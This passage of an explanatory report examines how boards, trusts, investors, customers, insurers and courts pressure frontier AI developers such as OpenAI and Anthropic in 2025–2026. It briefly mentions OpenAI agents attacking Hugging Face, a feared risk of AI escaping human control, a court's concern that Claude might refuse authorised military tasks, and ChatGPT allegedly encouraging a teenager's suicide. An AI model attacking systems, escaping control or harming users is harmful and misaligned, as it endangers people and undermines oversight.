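Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September 2026 helps a little with the first problem. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also joined the Foundation's safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. The attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who weren't also directors of the company. Kolter was one and Christiano appears to be the second, so the deadline may have partly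 prompted his appointment.

Christiano seems to be more than a token appointment, judging by what he wrote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that AI will irreversibly escape human control in the very near term, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, it is too early to say what his seat has achieved, because committee members can lose arguments in private without outsiders knowing.

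### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are meant to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The Trust's special Class T share lets it elect a majority of the directors. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

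The Trust's majority is less secure than it appears. Anthropic has seven directors, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four as the Trust's. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold most of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on that committee.

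So if the Trust wanted to remove Amodei and the founders didn't, it would have three dependable votes out of seven. It would have to persuade the seventh director, and it couldn't replace that director if they refused.

The founders' votes come from another special share, called Class F. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however little of the company its holders own, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders directs the share, so four people can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. This is somewhat safer than leaving the decision to Amodei alone, as long as the founders are willing to disagree with him.

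The Trust can also lose its powers through a change to its rules. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by Anthropic's advisers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways the rules could originally be changed. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the Trust could elect most of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the size of the supermajority required was to grow over time. This power was meant as a failsafe for investors in case the trustees behaved badly, but shareholders could also use it if the trustees did their job and investors disliked the result.

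The share listing seems to have given that role to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. If he is right, the Trust is well protected against outside investors but not against a popular chief executive backed by staff, the combination that beat OpenAI's board.

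Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. Its recent appointments fit this description. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, and Anthropic later added Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Both know a lot about institutions under pressure, but they would need someone else to tell them whether a test of a model was any good. If that person works for Amodei, the Trust has the same problem as OpenAI's old board.

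### What a listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI has been preparing its own listing. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary (2026) expected the listings to increase pressure from shareholders to sell products faster.

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so they can't use votes to put pressure on the company. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure models are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* carries the full statement. The founders' control makes the promise easier to keep but leaves shareholders no way to enforce it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as ruling out slowing down unilaterally, except for admitting embedded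 evaluators. That reading is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise.

The share price can still put pressure on directors. Anthropic's employees hold shares, and most can't sell all of theirs for up to 180 days after the listing. If the directors did something drastic before then, many employees would see their savings shrink before they could sell all their shares. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in 2023, while waiting for their share sale.

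Money is also a constraint, though less so in the short run. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing brought in roughly $79 billion more. Together, that is about three times what it owes in the first year, so Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model by several months, but it could not afford several years without growth.

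The listing favours caution in at least one way. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. People who own no shares can't bring such a claim, even if the company's conduct harms them. But the law is lenient towards directors who make an informed decision with no personal interest in it, so the plaintiffs would probably need evidence that the board hadn't considered the danger at all.

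### What investors have got for their money

Large investors have won changes at OpenAI, mostly ones that made it more like an ordinary business. OpenAI's October 2024 funding round reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and received the full amount.

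In the first section's inequality, *L* was $20 billion and *p* was close to one, because the penalty was written into the deal. The attorneys general also had a veto, since they could have gone to court, and they wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. OpenAI satisfied both SoftBank and the attorneys general by giving investors ordinary shares with no cap on their profits and leaving the Foundation in control of the board. OpenAI's executives wanted a more conventional structure anyway. A condition seems to work best when it specifies a date and a sum, and when the developer can meet it without giving up anything it values.

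Safety conditions have a poorer record. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that their technology wouldn't go to military use and that Google would set up an ethics board. Very little about the board became public, and Google's later pledge on weapons didn't last either. Once the sale was complete, the founders were Google employees and had no money to withhold. SoftBank, by contrast, still had most of its $40 billion round to pay when it set its deadline. An investor who wants a developer to do safety work could copy SoftBank by paying in instalments and having an outsider confirm the work before each payment.

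Very few investors can now bargain like this. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which was then worth about $350 billion. That would buy less than 3% of the company. At the listing price a year later, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted would have bought less than 0.003%.

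A large stake may come without a vote. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which don't vote on general matters. Their influence comes from supplying Anthropic with computing power, which the next section covers.

Small investors have even less voting power. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them. That would be about $16 billion of shares. If they all voted the same way, they would have roughly 1% of the votes.

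### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders in listed companies can put a question to a vote at the annual meeting. Under US rules, someone who has held $25,000 of shares for a year can submit a proposal, and $2,000 is enough after three years. The vote is usually advisory. Companies can leave out proposals that interfere with ordinary business, so shareholders tend to ask for reports and committees. None of the proposals below asked a company to delay a model.

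| Company | Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Board committee on AI risks | About 10% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Report on where AI training data comes from | About 36% |

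The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate how many outside shareholders were worried. Mark Zuckerberg, who opposed the proposal, has about 61% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so at least 40% of the remaining votes must have been in favour. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, so more than a third of the rest supported the proposal there. At both companies the founders can defeat any proposal, even if every other shareholder supports it. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June 2026, also concentrates power in Elon Musk.

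Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, yet their shareholders rejected the proposals too. Big index funds own a large part of both companies and rarely vote against management on such questions. Vanguard, one of the largest, supported none of the environmental and social proposals it voted on in the 2024 proxy season. Lobbying a handful of fund managers would probably do more to get these proposals passed than lobbying thousands of small investors.

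The proposal with the most support in the table came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that often opposes the aims of other activist shareholders.

Shareholders may find it harder to get a vote on their proposals. In November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, said they would stop ruling on most disputes over which proposals companies may leave off the ballot, so companies have less reason to worry that the regulator will object. At Anthropic, people who bought shares in the listing can't submit a proposal until November 2027, and the founders will be able to vote down any proposal they submit.

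A shareholder proposal can put a warning on record even if it is defeated. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The votes didn't change Meta's conduct in time, but they make it hard for its directors to claim that nobody warned them. Such a record probably matters more for harms that end in lawsuits than for a catastrophe that leaves no time to sue.

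### When should a board be expected to act?

A board is most likely to succeed with a limited order based on a specific finding, such as delaying one model until it passes a particular test. Staff can check the reason, and the company loses only a few months of sales. Dismissing a chief executive for a pattern of dishonesty is much harder, because the evidence is scattered, much of it is confidential, and he can tell every employee his side. Dismissal may still be necessary if he is hiding the test results.

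Boards often act too slowly to stop an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about three days in July 2026, and no board could have met, understood the logs and voted in that time. Directors can instead decide in advance what should trigger a stop and who must carry it out. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which set price limits in calm periods and halt trading automatically when prices move past them.

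For anything slower, directors need their own information. A safety committee could employ a few technical staff who report to it rather than to the chief executive. It could also have the embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo brief it directly, without executives in the room. This would cost very little compared with a training run, and it would have meant that OpenAI's old board didn't have to rely on one director's memo.

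Developers and their directors now have better legal protection when they put their mission ahead of profit. OpenAI Group's directors have to put the mission first on safety questions, so a shareholder who lost money from a halted release would have a weak case against them. Anthropic has warned investors in its filing that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which makes it harder for them to claim they were misled.

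A board planning to replace the chief executive needs a successor who has already agreed to take the job, knows the company and will keep supporting the board's decision. It also has to tell the largest investors and computing suppliers before they hear about it from the press, but not so early that they can prevent it. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret but had nobody ready to explain the decision to Microsoft or the staff.

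Staff support is the hardest of these to arrange in advance, though it may be easier to win than in 2023. OpenAI's employees then had no safety finding to weigh against their shares and their loyalty to Altman. Since then, hundreds of them have signed the July letter on pacing, and many have become frightened of their own products. If directors halted a dangerous model and published the test results within the hour, many employees might take their side. Directors could better estimate how many by talking to employees beforehand without the chief executive present.

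## What can customers, suppliers and insurers demand?

Very few customers or suppliers can force a frontier developer to do anything, because the developer can usually find others. The main exceptions are the few companies that supply chips and computing power, and the US government. Those companies have hardly ever asked for more safety, and in 2026 the government used its buying power to demand fewer safeguards from Anthropic. Insurers could in principle charge reckless developers more, but many are trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether.

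In the first section's inequality ($pL > C$), the loss *L* from a customer's departure depends on how much the customer pays and how long the developer takes to replace it. If a customer pays $100 million a year and the developer takes three months to resell the computing capacity, *L* is about $25 million. A developer with more demand than chips loses almost nothing when a customer leaves. Suppliers have more leverage than you would expect from their bills, because a developer that loses half its chips may lose half its sales, regardless of what it paid for the chips.

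### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In autumn 2025, officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use its model Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, most of which the two sides agree on, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

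Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It refused to give up two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a person making the decision. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons. Both bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so officials could have broken the terms without the company finding out.

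The contract itself gave the Pentagon very little leverage. The full $200 million, spread over two years, came to about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion that February. Annualised revenue had been about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it was rising by roughly $100 million a day, as much as the Pentagon would pay in a year. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another vendor.

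On 24 February Hegseth made a much larger threat. If Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from working with it. Congress had created the label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

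Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. A company that made aircraft parts for the Pentagon and used Claude only in its accounts department would have had to give up either Claude or its Pentagon work. Lin called this a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company through its trading partners. It let a customer that provided less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue threaten a far larger share.

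Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 14% of its annualised revenue and 20 times what the Pentagon agreement paid per year. Anthropic had an obvious reason to estimate high. In March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. The claims are partly compatible, because the Pentagon's formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, while the estimate assumed that Anthropic would lose business with contractors more generally. Still, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

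Giving in would also have hurt Anthropic, which helps explain why it refused. Many of its staff had joined because of its reputation for safety, and employees at rival companies were publicly taking its side. It may also have expected a court to block the label, which would reduce *L*.

Giving in might not have helped much, either. In court, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly change Claude's behaviour whatever its contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February wouldn't have saved the company. But Amodei couldn't have known this at the time, and the Pentagon was still willing to make a deal. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

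### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two different laws to label Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, but said the Pentagon is free to choose another AI vendor.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which dealt with the other law, refused to suspend the label in April. It was partly because the court was reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the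 Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The judges saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law didn't require a bad motive.

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government only had to win once to put contractors at legal risk.

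On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for that prediction.

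The ruling could affect other AI developers if it stands. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to do certain things. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could make a similar argument about any of them. A developer that wants military business now has a reason to avoid safeguards that officials might dislike, even if nobody has threatened it.

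The Pentagon could replace Claude, but doing so took months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department was on course to finish moving its classified AI work about seven months after the label.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it in the spring. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic now offers a newer version through Amazon's government cloud, but only to public-sector security teams that pass its vetting. Some organisations in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months, but this is their own count, and Anthropic hasn't said how many were serious or how many have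 been fixed. Still, Anthropic could set conditions for government buyers because it was selling something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

### What rivals agreed to

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the label. The staff letters that week had tried to prevent this kind of substitution.

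OpenAI's first published terms barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore widen what was allowed by changing its own policy. Sam Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance within days. By July, OpenAI was describing its limits more firmly. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's principles, under which its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

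These are very close to the limits Anthropic had asked for. One explanation is that OpenAI's limits are weaker than they sound. Suppose an agency legally buys the location records of ten million Americans and wants a model to look for patterns in them. A contract that bans only unlawful surveillance might permit this, while Anthropic's ban was meant to cover uses that current law allows. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". The other explanation is that the dispute was mostly about Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin found. Both could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each explains without seeing the full contracts.

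The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, Thayer (2026), writing for the conservative America First Policy Institute, objects that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander can't wait for a software company's permission during a battle, and a Pentagon official claimed that Anthropic had wanted the military to call it for exceptions. The danger was smaller than officials first suggested, because Anthropic had no technical way to switch Claude off once the military had it. Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does little to justify punishing Anthropic's other customers.

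### Buyers want different things

Customers can press developers to loosen safeguards, although advocates of AI safety often think of them as a possible force for caution. The Pentagon got most of Anthropic's restrictions removed through ordinary negotiation, before Hegseth threatened anything. Some requests for fewer safeguards are sensible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A public health agency presumably has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

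Businesses tend to ask for protection against risks they would bear themselves. A data leak would hurt them directly, so they have persuaded developers not to train models on their data by default. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, so no single customer has much reason to use its bargaining power to prevent one. A bank that pays $5 million a year might prefer a developer that lets outsiders inspect its safeguards, but it would rather another bank insist on this. If 200 such customers made the same demand together, they would put $1 billion a year at stake, but no such group is known to have formed.

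### The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

Consumers have the same problem, but they can sometimes organise around a single event. The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, partly over a donation by OpenAI's president to a political group supporting Trump. It grew quickly after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. In early March the organisers claimed more than 1.5 million people had "taken action". That figure included people who had signed up on the campaign's website or shared its message, so it doesn't show how many cancelled their subscriptions.

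Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app usage, provided more independent data. It found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% on 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of about 9%. Downloads of the app fell by 13% that day, while downloads of the Claude app rose by 51%. Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps.

The boycott was clearly real, but these figures don't show that it did OpenAI much financial harm. A rise of 295% means roughly four times as many uninstalls as the day before, which could still be a very small share of users. People can also delete the app but keep paying, or use ChatGPT in a browser. OpenAI had recently reported about 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers. If all 1.5 million people in the organisers' count had been subscribers paying $20 a month and had left for a year,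 OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscribers and $360 million, which is less than 2% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The true loss was probably much smaller.

OpenAI nevertheless changed its contract within days of the deal. It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed, because OpenAI's staff and the press were also objecting. The lost subscriptions may have mattered less than the public sight of users moving to a competitor that was trying to hire the same researchers. The change was also a small concession for OpenAI, which said it had never intended to allow domestic surveillance. A boycott that asked the company to delay its next model would need to do it far more harm.

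Switching to Claude was easy, which helped the boycott grow but limited what it could achieve, because people who switched were rewarding one frontier developer at another's expense. That makes sense for someone who objects to a particular contract, but is much less useful to someone who wants all developers to slow down.

### Why suppliers rarely ask for safety

Nvidia and TSMC are much harder to replace than any customer. Nvidia has never asked developers to publish a safety framework, but if it refused to sell more than 10,000 chips to any developer that hadn't published one, nearly every developer would comply at once, because writing a framework is much easier than coping with a shortage of chips.

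Suppliers don't use this power mainly because they make more money when developers grow faster. They have also come to depend on their customers. Anthropic's suppliers, for example, are presumably building data centres expecting it to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, so if either stopped supplying it, that company's stake would lose value.

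Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build competing models, so a developer could complain that a safety condition was an attempt to hold back a rival. Competition authorities might agree, especially if several suppliers imposed the same condition together. Cloud providers also promise their customers privacy, so they often can't see whether a customer is training a dangerous model or serving an ordinary one.

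A cloud provider can act against a powerful customer if the evidence is embarrassing enough. In September 2025, after months of employee protests and a Guardian report that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. But no frontier developer is known to have lost chips or cloud services because its models were unsafe.

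Companies that supply data have less power. Newspapers and websites such as Reddit have mostly asked developers for money, and a developer that has already copied their text doesn't need them for its current models. Companies that pay people to write and label training data are replaceable too. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one such company, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to take their work elsewhere because they didn't want a competitor's partner to see it.

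### When the developer is the supplier

Many companies depend on frontier developers, just as those developers depend on chipmakers. Cursor, a popular programming tool, lets its users choose among models from several companies. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it planned to end the tool's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX owns xAI, so OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor.

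Cursor had about 11 weeks to prepare. It could offer its users other models, and OpenAI would lose Cursor's payments, so each side had some leverage. But an individual customer who had built her work around using OpenAI's models in Cursor could do very little except switch tools or models. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it restricted access to its models for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

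In both cases, developers used their power as suppliers against competitors. They could use the same power for safety, for example by refusing to sell to a company that removed safeguards against misuse. Anthropic uses it this way when it vets security teams that want Mythos. But before business customers threaten to leave, they have to consider how quickly the developer could cut them off. A company that can switch to another model in a week can bargain much harder than one that needs six months.

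### How insurance could reward caution

An insurer sets its price by estimating how likely a developer is to face a claim and how large the claim would be, then adding its own costs and profit. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay $500 million in damages. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If better monitoring would halve the chance, the insurer could take about $5 million off the annual price, and the developer would save money if the monitoring cost less than that.

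Insurers can also refuse to cover certain harms or require audits before they sell a policy. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay for the resulting accidents, so it has a stronger reason to check carefully than an auditor who only wants to be hired again. But insurance can make a developer careless if it covers every loss in full, so policies usually leave the policyholder to pay the first part of any loss.

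A small market for this kind of cover began in 2025. In May, insurers at Lloyd's of London started selling a policy designed by a start-up, Armilla, that could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. In July, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a set of safety tests for AI agents and insurance for companies that passed them. In early 2026, the voice company ElevenLabs announced an insurance policy based on those tests. These policies mostly concern businesses that sell or use AI products, not the training of frontier models.

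By contrast, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three larger insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, drafted by the data company Verisk, to ordinary business liability policies.

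Frontier developers have had trouble getting enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up its own insurance company. This might help it save for future claims, but would add little outside pressure, because OpenAI would be setting its own conditions.

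### Losses too large to insure

Ordinary insurance works because most customers don't have accidents in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the total will rarely be more than $130 million. But if all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, one flaw could affect them all at once. The expected cost is still $100 million, but now it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of capital could pay the independent claims, but a $10 billion loss would bankrupt it.

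A single enormous accident causes a different problem. An insurer can't pay out more than it has, so if its capital is *K* and the damage would be *D*, its expected payment is

$$p \times \min(D, K)$$

where *p* is the chance of the accident. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million, and it would base its price on that. The developer would then pay for about 1% of the danger it creates. Refusing to sell it any insurance wouldn't help much either, because the developer couldn't pay $1 trillion itself. And if the accident killed most people, nobody would be left to make a claim.

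The nuclear industry faces a milder version of this problem. American law requires the owner of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle anything beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, since it would have to help pay for their accidents. The pool would still cover only a small part of the worst losses, and with so few frontier developers, one bankruptcy could leave it badly short.

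Insurance also depends on the law, because a developer has little reason to insure against harms it cannot be made to pay for. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes rewarding caution with protection from lawsuits. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a high standard of care, and certified developers would be safe from some claims over their customers' misuse of AI. These bodies could carry out the same inspections as an insurer, and developers would have a strong reason to take part.

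However, a certifier doesn't have to pay for the damage if it approves a dangerous company. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, and developers might choose the most lenient one. To guard against this, his proposal has the government oversee the certifiers. That may be enough for common harms, but a person injured by a certified developer's model could still lose the right to sue over its misuse without gaining an insurer to pay her.

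## Do lawsuits and public campaigns change what developers do?

Lawsuits have cost frontier developers a lot of money and made embarrassing documents public, but they have rarely changed how a company builds its models. The clearest change came at OpenAI after parents sued over their son's suicide, though regulators were also pressing for similar changes. Protesters have achieved less, and no demonstration is known to have delayed a model.

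### How a lawsuit puts pressure on a company

Someone who sues a developer can ask the court to order a change, such as an age check, and to award damages. She can also make the company hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, which American lawyers call discovery. If the two sides settle, they can agree on terms that a judge might have had no power to impose.

Judges rarely order a change before trial, because the plaintiff first has to show that she will probably win and that money couldn't repair the harm done by waiting. Damages come only after a verdict, and often after an appeal. Discovery, in which the company has to hand over internal documents, starts sooner and can hurt the company even if it later wins. The parties can settle at any time, but a settlement usually ends discovery, so the public may never see the documents.

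Most people can't sue a developer, because a plaintiff needs an injury of her own. A researcher who fears next year's model has no case, however good her evidence. Authors can sue over copied books, and parents can sue over a child's death. Donors usually can't sue a charity that strays from its purpose, because enforcing that purpose is the state attorney general's job. According to Fortune (2026), a donor can get around this rule by proving fraud, which means showing that the charity lied to her when she gave. Elon Musk spent two years trying to prove that OpenAI had lied to him in this way.

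### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a nonprofit and used it to build a business. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars, the removal of both men and the reversal of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI called the suit an attempt by Musk, who owns xAI, to undermine a competitor.

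In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went on. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She offered him an early trial on his main claims, but OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial began. By then, a court would have had to undo deals with investors to reverse the restructuring.

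The documents did more damage to OpenAI than the judge's orders did. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, she quoted Brockman's private notes from 2017, including the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they couldn't claim to be committed to this if they changed their position three months later. Mira Murati also testified about the internal safety board, and Ilya Sutskever about his memo on Altman. Reporters had already described some of this, but without sworn testimony.

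However, Musk's lawyers chose what to look for, and they wanted evidence about money and broken promises. The public learned about OpenAI's safety practices mainly when they were relevant to Altman's honesty.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed in August 2024, too late to sue over breaches of trust he should have discovered before August 2021. The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

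The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that Musk promised to appeal the verdict. By August he hadn't filed a notice of appeal, and the judge hadn't issued the separate final judgment he had requested so that he could appeal at once. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, although the judge doubted them because of the "fierce competition" in AI. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle all the remaining claims.

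Musk's suit embarrassed OpenAI and cost it legal fees, but the court never made it do anything differently. The attorneys general got OpenAI to leave its nonprofit in control, and they could have done so without Musk, though he may have helped by keeping the question in the news.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first case of its kind against the company. The parents say ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and encouraged him. They also say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement before his safety.

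Their lawyers treat ChatGPT as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, which lets them argue about design choices instead of what a chatbot is allowed to say. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

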